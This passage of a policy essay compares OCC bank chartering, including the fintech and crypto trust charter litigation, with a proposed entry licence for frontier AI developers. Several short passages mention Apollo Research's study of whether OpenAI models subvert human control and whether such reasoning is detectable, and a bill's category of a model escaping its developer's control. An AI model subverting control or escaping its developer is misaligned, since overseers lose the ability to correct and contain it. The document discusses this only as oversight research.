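| OCC field investigation | Interviews with organizers, officers and main shareholders; further documents on request | The whole application | The OCC gives written reasons for a denial and plans to publish every denial; much of the file stays confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six staff assessing risks | No company veto; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them |
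| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved employees | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert human control | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | Six weeks, studying OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results about internal-only models |

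The other two projects at OpenAI are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators see technical evidence that a bank examiner would not know how to interpret, but they have much less power to demand it. The OCC can refuse a charter to organizers who withhold information it needs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish which requests the company declined. That puts some pressure on OpenAI, but only after it has refused a request. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*,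 objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is legally correct, although ending the arrangement in the middle of an investigation would be embarrassing.

Access to staff is another weak point. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations at OpenAI seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A bank examiner can also question outsiders, and can rely on what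 they say without the applicant's confirmation.

Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion and little means of checking it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions. The public also sees only part of a bank application, but the agency that decides on it sees the whole application. Khan suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which a regulator would receive an unredacted version of each transparency report in confidence.

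Who should pay the examiner is also unsettled. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, only computing, equipment and workspace. New York's method of charging all large developers a share of the regulator's costs would avoid the problem, because no company could stop paying an examiner it disliked.

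### What this access could show before a model exists

Six evaluators spending a month at the applicant's office, with the employee-level access that Altman promised, could interview all 80 staff in a week if each did three interviews a day. They could read internal messages to see whether anyone had objected to the training schedule and what happened next. They could also find out whether the safety officer attended the meetings where managers made the important decisions, and whether the people who would operate the cluster had read the stopping conditions.

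Evaluators would learn almost nothing about an applicant's future model. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI are whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when the company uses its models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evaluators could begin to answer the first by reading how the applicant planned to reward its model. Answering the other three would require a model to test or a record of its use.

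METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also depended on existing systems. It examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a much broader subject than any single model, but each company still had to provide access to its most capable internal models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An entry examiner could have asked Anthropic years earlier where it would set such a threshold and who would check it, but could not have found out when a model would cross it.

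Even the findings about people would soon go out of date. If a company grew from 80 staff to 400 by the time its model was ready, it would have hired at least four fifths of them after the examiners left. The regulator could require approval of new senior managers, as the OCC does for three years, but the examiners would not have met most of the engineers watching the monitors at night.

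## Which firms need the licence: the fintech charter cases and the definition of a frontier developer

An examiner can question a company about its people, plan and money only if the law requires or allows that company to apply. The OCC has faced lawsuits on and off for ten years over whether it may charter a company that lends or moves money but takes no deposits. Financial technology (fintech) companies wanted the charter, and state regulators and rival bankers sued to stop the OCC from granting it. An AI law would probably face the opposite dispute, because many developers would want to fall outside its definition of a frontier developer.

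### Two readings of "the business of banking"

The National Bank Act allows the OCC to charter associations that carry on "the business of banking". The Act lists some of a bank's powers, such as discounting notes, receiving deposits, dealing in coin and lending, but it does not state which of them a company must use to count as a bank. The OCC addressed this in a 2003 regulation, which required a special purpose bank to perform at least one of three core functions: receiving deposits, paying checks or lending money.

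The dispute is about the words "at least one". Under that wording, a company that only makes loans would qualify. One that only moves money might also qualify, because the OCC regards some electronic payments as the modern equivalent of paying checks. *Second Circuit Dismisses New York State Challenge to OCC's Fintech Charter Authority* (Murphy, 2021), an analysis written for Congress, describes this regulation as the OCC's first explicit claim that it could charter national banks that take no deposits.

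The OCC argued that none of the powers in the Act's list is compulsory. It took its three functions from a separate provision, which defines a bank branch as a place that receives deposits, pays checks or lends money, and it read the "or" to mean that any one of them was enough. It also argued that "business of banking" was ambiguous, so courts should accept its reasonable interpretation as the agency in charge of the Act.

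The state regulators read the phrase as describing a single business that has to include taking deposits. Nineteenth-century dictionaries gave this reading some support, and so did a sentence Congress added to the Act in 1978, confirming that a national bank could limit itself to trust business. That addition would have been unnecessary if the OCC could already charter banks that didn't take deposits.

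The argument from 1978 is weaker than it looks, because Congress may simply have been correcting a ruling from the year before, when a federal court in New Jersey held that the OCC could not charter a trust-only bank. Still, the history supports the states more than the OCC, since the national charter was 140 years old before the OCC wrote this power into a regulation.

A company with a national charter would answer to a single federal regulator. It would no longer need many of its state licences and would be exempt from some state consumer rules. The companies saw this as relief from paperwork, while the states saw it as a way for companies to avoid consumer protection law.

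### Five years in court without an answer

In December 2016 the OCC published a paper proposing to accept charter applications from fintech companies, and in March 2017 it issued a draft supplement to its licensing manual. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators, sued in April, and New York's Department of Financial Services sued in May. Judges dismissed both cases because the OCC had not yet made a final decision.

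On 31 July 2018, the OCC decided to invite applications from fintech companies, including those that took no deposits. In its final supplement, it said it would hold them to the same standards as other national banks, and also asked for a contingency plan and a commitment to serve people whom banks tend to neglect. Both sets of state regulators sued again.

This time the two courts disagreed. In *Vullo v. OCC*, the New York superintendent's case, Judge Victor Marrero held in May 2019 that the "business of banking" unambiguously requires taking deposits. In October he set aside the regulation for all fintech applicants nationwide that did not take deposits. Between the two rulings, a judge in Washington dismissed the CSBS case, again because no charter had yet harmed anyone.

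The OCC appealed the New York judgment. By then Linda Lacewell had replaced Vullo, so the appeal is called *Lacewell v. OCC*. On 3 June 2021 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the judgment without deciding what the business of banking is. It found that New York lacked standing to sue because it had no actual or imminent injury, and that its claims were unripe because they depended on events that had not happened yet.

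New York supervised about 600 non-bank financial companies and feared losing authority over some of them, along with the annual assessments they paid. The court called this too speculative. As Murphy recounts, the OCC had not received any applications for the new charter from companies that took no deposits, so the charter had not preempted any New York law. Justia's case summary, *Lacewell v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2021), notes that the dismissal was "without prejudice", which left New York free to sue again once it had a real injury.

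CSBS had meanwhile filed a third suit, in December 2020, this time over a specific application. Figure Technologies had applied to open a digital national bank in Reno, Nevada, that would take uninsured deposits from institutions. CSBS argued that federal law requires every national bank to carry deposit insurance, and the OCC replied that the National Bank Act contains no such rule. The court never decided this question either, because Figure changed its application to seek insurance and CSBS dropped the case in January 2022.

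After three rounds of litigation, no company had received the disputed charter and no appeals court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Companies probably hesitated to spend a year and millions of dollars applying for a charter that a court might cancel, and the courts would not rule until a company applied. The 2003 regulation is still in force, and the charter's legality is still unsettled.

### The trust charter and the 2026 rule

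Fintech companies found it easier to get a national charter as trust banks. The 1978 amendment to the National Bank Act allows a national bank whose operations the OCC has limited to "those of a trust company and activities related thereto", so trust banks are exempt from the three core functions. In 2021 the OCC conditionally approved trust charters for three digital asset companies, Anchorage, Protego and Paxos. It approved five more in a single day in December 2025, including one for Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. The approvals continued in 2026 and included a politically disputed one for World Liberty.

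The OCC's regulation was narrower than the statute. It referred to a bank that limited itself to "fiduciary activities", such as acting as a trustee or managing a client's investments. A company that holds a customer's bitcoin and moves it on instruction has custody of the asset, but not necessarily a fiduciary's discretion over it. If most of a new bank's work is custody of this kind, a challenger could argue that the bank falls outside the OCC's rule.

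In February 2026 the OCC replaced "fiduciary activities" in the rule with "operations of a trust company and activities related thereto". It described the change as a clarification that aligned the regulation with the statute. The change removed the argument based on the old wording, but a regulation cannot give an agency more power than the statute does, so the dispute is now about the meaning of "trust company".

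ICBA, the community bankers' trade association, sued the OCC on 2 October 2026, arguing that the agency exceeded its statutory authority by granting trust charters to cryptocurrency companies (Williams, 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The charters at issue include those of Coinbase, Circle and Crypto.com (Ishtiaque, 2026, *American Bankers Sue OCC Over Crypto Bank Charters, Challenging Coinbase and Circle*). Sanneh (2026), in *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*, counts 21 national trust charters under threat.

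The bankers' best textual argument is that a trust company, as the term was ordinarily understood in 1978, looked after property as a fiduciary. "Activities related thereto" would then cover custody that supports fiduciary work, but not a business that consists mainly of custody, payments or managing the reserves behind a stablecoin. The bankers also complain that a trust bank can present itself as a national bank and compete with ICBA's members for customers' money while avoiding deposit insurance and some of the other obligations that come with deposits.

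In the OCC's favour, the statute does not contain the word "fiduciary". Trust companies have long held securities and other property for customers, often without any discretion over them, and a digital token is arguably another kind of property. Congress also knew about the practice when it passed the GENIUS Act in 2025, which gives the OCC a role in supervising some stablecoin issuers. But the power to supervise an issuer under that Act does not establish that the issuer is a trust company under a different statute.

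The OCC seems to have a stronger case for chartering a bank that mainly holds assets in custody than one that mainly processes payments. A court could therefore uphold some of the 21 charters and not others. By 6 December nobody had reported a ruling.

### What changed when courts stopped deferring

The OCC defended its fintech charter in 2018 partly by asking courts to defer to its interpretation of the law. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, courts had to accept the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

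Sanneh reports that the end of *Chevron* deference makes the bankers' argument easier. Under *Chevron*, ICBA would have had to show that the OCC's reading of "trust company" was unreasonable or that the statute clearly ruled it out. Now ICBA only has to persuade the judge that its own reading is better, even if the OCC's is reasonable.

Even after *Loper Bright*, a judge may give weight to an agency's experience, particularly if the agency has held the same view for a long time. The OCC's February rewording of its rule may not help it show that consistency, since ICBA can argue that the position is new, even if the OCC says it only clarified an old one. *Loper Bright* also left earlier decisions standing, including a 1995 one in which the Supreme Court read the "business of banking" broadly. And Judge Marrero ruled against the fintech charter while *Chevron* was still law, so the OCC could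 lose such cases even with deference.

It would therefore be risky to base an entry licence for AI developers on a statute that Congress passed for something else. President Biden relied on such a statute in 2023, when his executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Requiring developers to get permission would go much further than requiring them to report, and courts already expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance.

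Agencies' use of some old statutes is harder to challenge in court. Export control law, which the Commerce Department applied to two Anthropic models in June 2026, exempts most decisions made under it from the statute usually used to sue federal agencies, so an agency could stretch that law further before a court stopped it. But a company with billions of dollars to invest would still have to guess how long its permission would last, or how long it could operate without needing permission.

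In the trust charter cases, the applicants bear that risk. Coinbase, Circle and the others applied under the OCC's interpretation and met its conditions, but if ICBA wins, they may have to reorganize or give up their charters because of the OCC's mistake. An AI developer that had trained a model under a licence could not return to its earlier position, because the model would already exist.

### Who could sue over an AI licence, and when

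New York lost in *Lacewell* because no company had applied. ICBA is in a better position because the charters exist and its members compete with the companies that hold them. In 1970, the Supreme Court accepted competition as a basis for suing the Comptroller, in a case where data processing companies challenged a ruling that let national banks sell the same services.

Suppose Congress creates an entry licence for AI developers, and the company with 80 staff and $3 billion applies. If the regulator refuses, the company is clearly injured and can sue at once. If it approves, a rival laboratory might be able to sue by arguing that the newcomer does not meet the statutory standard. The rival would claim to be protecting the public, but it would also be trying to keep a competitor out of the market.

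A member of the public who thought the regulator had licensed a reckless company would probably find it much harder to sue than a company that was refused a licence. The harm would be a possible accident involving a model the company has not yet trained, and federal courts normally reject injuries that speculative. They would therefore hear complaints that the regulator was too strict more readily than complaints that it was too lax. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring published reasons and an internal appeal open to outsiders, but it cannot abolish the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show injury.

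States would be the other likely plaintiffs. New York's Department of Financial Services, the agency that lost in *Lacewell*, will also enforce the state's frontier AI law and collect fees from large developers. If a federal licence displaced state AI rules, the department could again argue that it would lose authority and revenue. Its case would be stronger than in *Lacewell* if a developer it already supervised had applied for the federal licence.

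New firms can also challenge a regulator's definition long after its adoption. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a truck stop that opened in 2018 to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule, because the six-year limit for suing began only when the rule first injured the business. An AI start-up founded in 2035 could similarly challenge a definition adopted in 2027. A threshold that Congress writes into the statute would be safer from this kind of challenge, though slower to change.

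### Computing power as the test

Most AI bills define the companies they cover by the computing power used in training. This measure suits an entry licence mainly because a company knows the figure, at least roughly, before it begins training. A regulator can check the figure against how many chips the company has rented and for how long.

The company in the example has 50,000 chips that together perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and cost $3.6 million a day. These are the times and costs at which its training run would reach three possible thresholds:

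| Operations | Time on this cluster | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 6 days | $21 million |
| 10²⁶ | 58 days | $208 million |
| 10²⁷ | 579 days | $2.1 billion |

The company's planned 90-day training run would cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and the July FRONTIER text use. But the company could avoid the licence by stopping after 57 days. Its model would be somewhat weaker, but it might accept that to start several months earlier.

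How much weaker the model would be is now less clear. On 4 December, Anthropic published figures on its training. backslashN (2026) points out in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figures indicate most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that this includes the later stages of training, and that the models include some that advanced the frontier. One reply notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

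If so, 10²⁶ is a poor threshold for defining a frontier model. It works better for defining a frontier developer, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is covered. Anthropic would almost certainly be covered, but a newcomer could fall outside the definition if it trained a model as capable as one of Anthropic's smaller ones and never attempted anything larger. This is a problem for an entry licence, which is meant to examine newcomers.

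Lowering the threshold could burden smaller firms. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have set it at 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, and that large companies could absorb the added expense more easily than small ones.

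Sacks's comparison uses the largest models, but on Anthropic's figures, some models that advanced the frontier are within a factor of ten of the line he rejects. He is right about who would be affected, since many start-ups can afford $21 million of computing. Whether that matters depends on what developers must do when they cross the line. Filing a name and a training plan at 10²⁵ would be a small burden, but waiting six months for an examiner's decision could put a young company out of business. It would therefore make sense to require only registration at 10²⁵ and a licence at a higher line.

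A regulator could also try to measure capability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer could stay within the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far more useful, and more dangerous.

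Loss has another disadvantage as a test for an entry licence, because nobody can measure it until the model exists. Developers can forecast it from smaller training runs, but a company that has never trained a model has none to show an examiner. Computing power is a crude test of danger, but an examiner can apply it before a new company has trained anything.

Any numerical threshold will need revision as methods improve. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. This avoids the OCC's habit of reinterpreting old words, but any change must wait for legislators to act.

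### A company with $3 billion and no revenue

Many bills add a financial test to spare small companies. The draft Great American AI Act sets the threshold at $500 million in revenue. SB 53 uses the same threshold for its "large" developers, measured over the previous calendar year.

The company with 80 staff has no revenue, so it would fall below the revenue threshold while spending $2 billion on chips. This is a realistic case. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product.

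A test based on last year's revenue would also react slowly. Suppose the company trains its model in 2027, releases it in early 2028 and earns $600 million by December. Under a rule like California's, it would first count as a large developer in January 2029, more than a year after it finished the model. Such a rule is adequate for annual safety reports, but it would make an entry licence useless.

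Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford a compliance department, and perhaps of how many people use its products, but not of what it is about to build. The July FRONTIER text required both revenue and heavy spending, so it would also have exempted this company, at least from the duties of large developers. A test of spending alone would work better for newcomers. ARI's threshold of $100 million in training costs over a year would cover the company about a month after it started renting the chips.

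Even that is too late for a decision before training begins. An entry law would have to count money the company has raised or committed to spend on computing. A regulator could verify this from the investment and cloud contracts that an examiner would want to see anyway.

### A company that adapts somebody else's model

Suppose a different start-up downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights). The original training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The start-up uses another 10²⁴ operations to make the model better at finding flaws in software. On the 50,000-chip cluster, the extra training would take 14 hours and cost about $2 million. Has the start-up developed a frontier model?

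SB 53 counts the original training run and any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If this includes training that another company paid for, the start-up is well over the threshold, but so is a university laboratory that spends $2,000 fine-tuning the same model to answer questions about medieval law. If inherited training doesn't count, the start-up is far below the threshold, even though its model may be more dangerous than the original.

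Under a compromise in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. In this example the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 80-person start-up's entire training run, so the rule would exempt both the start-up and the university. Adding dangerous abilities or removing safeguards can take very little computing, so no proportion is likely to separate the start-up from the university.

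In a similar arrangement in banking, a fintech company finds the customers and a chartered bank makes the loans. The bank remains responsible, and examiners can inspect what its partner does. An AI developer that sells access to its model over the internet could likewise monitor its customers and cut them off. A developer that has published the model's weights can do neither, and cannot know who has downloaded them.

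An entry licence is therefore unsuitable for most companies that adapt open models. A regulator would do better to examine the original developer's decision to publish the model, and to rely on ordinary law to deal with what adapters do with it. It could still require a licence for an adapter whose own training run exceeds the licensing threshold, since that company has the computing power and some of the skills of a frontier developer.

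### A foreign developer

The July FRONTIER text includes developers in foreign commerce, so it could cover a company in Hangzhou, but an American examiner could visit that company only if it agreed.

Bunq and Nubank had to apply to the OCC because they wanted to serve American depositors from an American bank. Foreign AI developers need much less from the United States. If a developer rents chips in an American data centre, the regulator can require the data centre's owner to check the developer's licence. If it sells a service to American businesses, the regulator can threaten to block those sales. If it trains its model abroad and publishes the weights, the regulator may have no transaction to block.

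This also gives Americans a way to avoid the licence. The eight researchers could found their company in a country that doesn't require one and rent chips there. The licence requirement would not stop them, though their investors and customers might object and export controls might limit the supply of chips.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that domestic rules would slow Chinese developers as well, because they would have less capable American models to distil (train on the models' answers) and fewer American advances to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind American ones, but would become less so as the gap closed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts the gap at rarely more than six to twelve months.

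Amodei wants to combine domestic regulation with tighter controls on chips, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation. These measures do not depend on a licence, and they constrain foreign developers in ways a licence cannot. This suggests that a law should apply the entry examination only where the regulator can enforce it: to training in the United States, by companies under American control or on American chips.

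### Training, internal use or release?

Defining the company does not settle what it needs permission to do. Amodei's essay of 30 November is useful here because it attaches duties to three separate moments. It proposes five principles for federal law. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes them as applying only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. A developer would assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or put one to use inside the company, and would disclose serious incidents.
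2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a release, internal use or training itself.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
4. A "speed limit" would impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
5. Companies could not pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

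None of these is an entry licence, because the government would judge training runs and models instead of companies. But the list includes the start of training, and a newcomer enters the field when it starts its first frontier training run. If the company had to submit a risk assessment before that run and the government could stop it, the two systems would look quite similar.

An entry licence and a power to block training would differ in who bears the burden of proof. Amodei would let the government block training that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined administrative process, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The company could presumably proceed unless officials made that finding, whereas under an entry licence it would have to wait until officials were satisfied. The OCC refused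 bunq because its organizers could not support their forecasts, but under a blocking power the OCC would have had to show that the bank was likely to fail.

This matters most when there is little evidence, such as before a company has trained a model. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is an extreme case. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No official could prove that about a model that did not exist yet. Critics said the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions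 on state law. Amodei's later principles are considerably stronger, although he did not specify how much proof the government would need.

Requiring permission at release would give officials a finished model to test. But it would come too late to prevent harm inside the company, and it would not cover a developer that used its model only for its own research.

Requiring developers to get permission before they use a new model internally would deal with both problems, and there would still be a model to test. Amodei's speed limit applies at the same stage. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During Anthropic's wait, staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research that would make later models more capable.

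Those uses are hard to separate. Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new AI regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a coding assistant that improves a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and whether one that ran experiments and picked the best results would. A security engineer might also use the model to speed up software that the research team depends on. A vague definition would invite the same kind of litigation as the "business of banking", except that the disputed activity would take place on a company's private servers. Evaluators inside the company could look at the records, but somebody would still have to decide how to classify each task.

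The start of training is easier to define. A company knows when it begins a large run, which needs thousands of chips, and the owner of the data centre can see the power they draw. The law would have to base the requirement on the run's intended size, because a company that needed a licence only on reaching 10²⁶ operations would by then have been training for two months. It would also have to forbid a company that had declared a smaller run from continuing past that threshold.

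The start of the first large training run is the best trigger for a licence that judges companies. By then the company has hired its managers and signed its contracts, so an examiner has something to inspect, but there is no model yet to steal or misuse. Internal use and release are better points for judging the model. A law could require a company licence once, before the first run, and tests of each later model at those two points, so that an established developer would not have to reapply for a company licence every few months.

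The same trigger would have to cover one case besides training. A newcomer could gain control of a frontier model by buying another company's weights or taking over a bankrupt developer. Bank regulators close the equivalent gap by reviewing people who want to buy control of an existing bank. An AI law would have to treat buying unpublished frontier weights the same way as training them.

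## Discretion, published reasons and political influence

A law can specify fairly precisely when a company needs a licence, but not whether it deserves one. The OCC's criteria use words such as "competent", "sufficient" and "reasonably", which leave the agency discretion. Officials know what they must consider but not how much weight to give it, so two honest examiners could disagree about the same application.

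Congress could replace this judgement with a checklist, for example by requiring every chief executive to have managed a bank for ten years. Applicants would know what was required, but some would hire a person who had managed a bank badly for ten years, and the examiner would have to accept that person. Discretion lets an examiner act on a weakness that nobody thought to list, but it also lets an official favour a friend or punish an enemy and present the decision as a judgement about competence.

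### What a refused applicant can do

The OCC must give written reasons when it refuses a charter. The applicant can then appeal to the OCC's Ombudsman, who works outside the licensing division and reports to the Comptroller, the head of the agency. An appeal may help if the licensing staff misread the application, but is less likely to if the Comptroller already supports the refusal.

The applicant can also sue, though the Supreme Court's decision in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) limits what a judge may do. A group in Hartsville, South Carolina, had applied for a national bank charter. The Comptroller rejected the application in a short letter because he was not convinced that the area needed another bank, a factor the OCC no longer has to consider. An appeals court ordered a trial at which the organizers could have presented their case again from the start.

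The Supreme Court reversed that order. It held that a judge should decide only whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful, based on the record the agency had. If the explanation is too limited to review, the judge can ask the officials for a fuller one. If the record does not support the stated reason, the judge sends the case back to the agency rather than granting the charter.

Under this test, bunq would have to show that the OCC had no reasonable basis for doubting its loss forecast. Persuading a judge that the forecast was right would not be enough. Most refused applicants would probably do better to fix the problem and reapply than to sue. Still, the test offers some protection against abuse, because an official with a bad motive has to find a respectable reason that the file supports.

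### Refusals come with reasons, approvals mostly do not

The OCC has no matching duty to explain an approval. SEON gives the example of Mercury, a financial technology company. In its April 2026 approval letter, the OCC said Mercury's proposal met "certain regulatory and policy requirements" but did not list them. The OCC promised in June to publish every denial, but this did not change its practice for approvals.

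Approval letters can be long, but most of their reasoning concerns whether the OCC may charter the type of bank proposed. In a typical letter, *Corporate Decision #1380* (2 July 2026), the OCC conditionally approved Connectia Trust, a subsidiary of Sony Bank in Tokyo that plans to issue a dollar stablecoin for use on the Sony group's platforms. Two bank trade groups and two community groups had objected, questioning, among other things, whether the stablecoin was really an uninsured deposit, whether the public had seen enough of the application, and whether the OCC could wind up such a bank if it failed.

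The OCC answered the legal objections in detail, with footnotes, but addressed profitability in a single sentence. It wrote that it had considered whether the business model could achieve and maintain profitability "and found favorably", without giving a forecast or a comparison with similar companies. A month later, it refused bunq under the same requirement and explained why at length.

SEON suggests that objectors prompted the OCC to make this finding, but it overlooked a similar one. Five weeks earlier, in *Corporate Decision #1377* (2026), the OCC had used nearly the same sentence about Laser Digital, a digital asset business owned by the Japanese financial group Nomura. Objectors may well have prompted both findings, since each appears in a reply to critics. But the wording looks like a stock answer, and it reveals almost nothing about Connectia.

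Two earlier OCC letters, *Application to Charter Ripple National Trust Bank* (2025) and *Corporate Decision #1367* (2026), show how the stock answers developed. The second approved a trust bank for the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com.

| Proposed trust bank | Approval date | Minimum capital | Explicit favourable finding on management | Explicit favourable finding on profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
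| Ripple | 12 December 2025 | $11.7 million | No | No |
| Crypto.com | 20 February 2026 | $15 million | Yes | No |
| Laser Digital | 29 May 2026 | $6.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Connectia | 2 July 2026 | $60 million | No | Yes |

The capital requirements differ by a factor of nine. The banks' sizes and plans may justify the difference, but the OCC did not show its calculation for any of them.

The OCC's treatment of past misconduct is harder to follow. Critics of Ripple, Crypto.com and Laser Digital all pointed to enforcement actions against affiliated companies. Each time, the OCC replied that any link to the new bank's planned activities was "attenuated" and that supervisors could deal with it later. In Ripple's case, it added that agencies were no longer pursuing many of the actions. Yet it refused Wise largely because of an affiliate's record. The difference may be justified, because Wise's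 bank would have taken over the affiliate's customers and most of its controls. But the OCC did not explain what made the other links weak, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated similar applicants alike.

In all four cases, commenters complained that they had seen too little of the application. The OCC replied each time that the commenters had still sent substantial comments. This is a poor answer, because a trade association can write at length about the National Bank Act without seeing any financial projections.

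The OCC has some good reasons to be brief. A full explanation could reveal an applicant's plans to its competitors, and customers might read official praise of a bank's managers as a guarantee. The agency could still write a paragraph on each criterion and leave out the confidential figures.

In licensing AI developers, reasons for approvals would matter at least as much as reasons for refusals. A company that is mistakenly refused bears most of the harm and has a strong incentive to challenge the decision. But if a regulator mistakenly licensed a reckless developer, the harm would fall on people who took no part in the application. The regulator could publish which security tests a developer had passed without describing the developer's defences, and give its full reasoning to a congressional committee or an inspector general.

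### The applications that disappear

Many weak applications never receive a decision. SEON notes that organizers may give up after a prefiling meeting or withdraw later, and that the OCC may return a filing as incomplete. The OCC's public database can show that an applicant withdrew, but not what examiners had told the applicant.

The published decisions are therefore a misleading sample. Suppose 40 groups approach the OCC. Ten give up after the first meeting and three withdraw later. The OCC returns five applications, refuses two and approves 20. Counting only the published decisions gives an approval rate of 91 percent (20 of 22), although only half of the original groups succeeded.

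The missing cases could hide strictness or unfairness. If examiners quietly discouraged good applicants whose business they disliked, those applicants would have no written reasons to appeal. They might also decide not to complain, because they would need the same officials' goodwill if they applied again. But a private warning can save a weak applicant a year of expense and a public refusal that might frighten its investors. Companies would probably be less frank in early meetings if the OCC published everything they said.

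A regulator could keep its conversations with applicants private and still publish how many applicants withdrew or had their filings returned, at what stage, and which criterion the main problem concerned. If there were very few applicants, even these figures might identify them. Perhaps only five or ten new companies a year would apply to train frontier models, so an AI regulator might have to delay publishing the figures.

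### Does licensing turn into case law?

If the written criteria are vague and the agency explains little, applicants look at what it has approved before. *Skinny Charters* (Zaring, 2025) argues that officials do the same, and that licensing therefore drifts towards common law, in which judges build up rules by deciding new cases like similar old ones. Zaring finds this ironic because licensing was meant to replace the common law approach, which generally lets people act first and answer for any harm in court afterwards. A licensing agency instead decides in advance who may act.

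Zaring tested the idea with WCopyFind, a plagiarism program that searches documents for shared wording. He ran it on the ten most recent approval letters for national banks and the ten most recent for national trust banks, which dated from 2017 to 2021. He set it to find phrases of at least five words that matched by at least 80 percent.

The median overlap between whole letters was 25 percent. Among trust banks, it was 57 percent for the conditions sections and 78 percent for the conclusions. The conclusions for Anchorage and Protego, two digital asset companies, were identical. Letters for newly founded banks resembled each other more than they resembled letters for existing banks changing their charters. The OCC took 189 days on average to approve a bank and 128 to approve a trust bank.

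The figures are approximate. Zaring reports 200 comparisons, although 20 letters form only 190 pairs, and he describes ten trust charters in one place and 11 in another. The main difficulty is that he treats the overlap in text as evidence that the OCC follows precedent, when an agency that imposes standard conditions would reuse the text anyway, just as a landlord uses the same lease for every tenant without following precedent.

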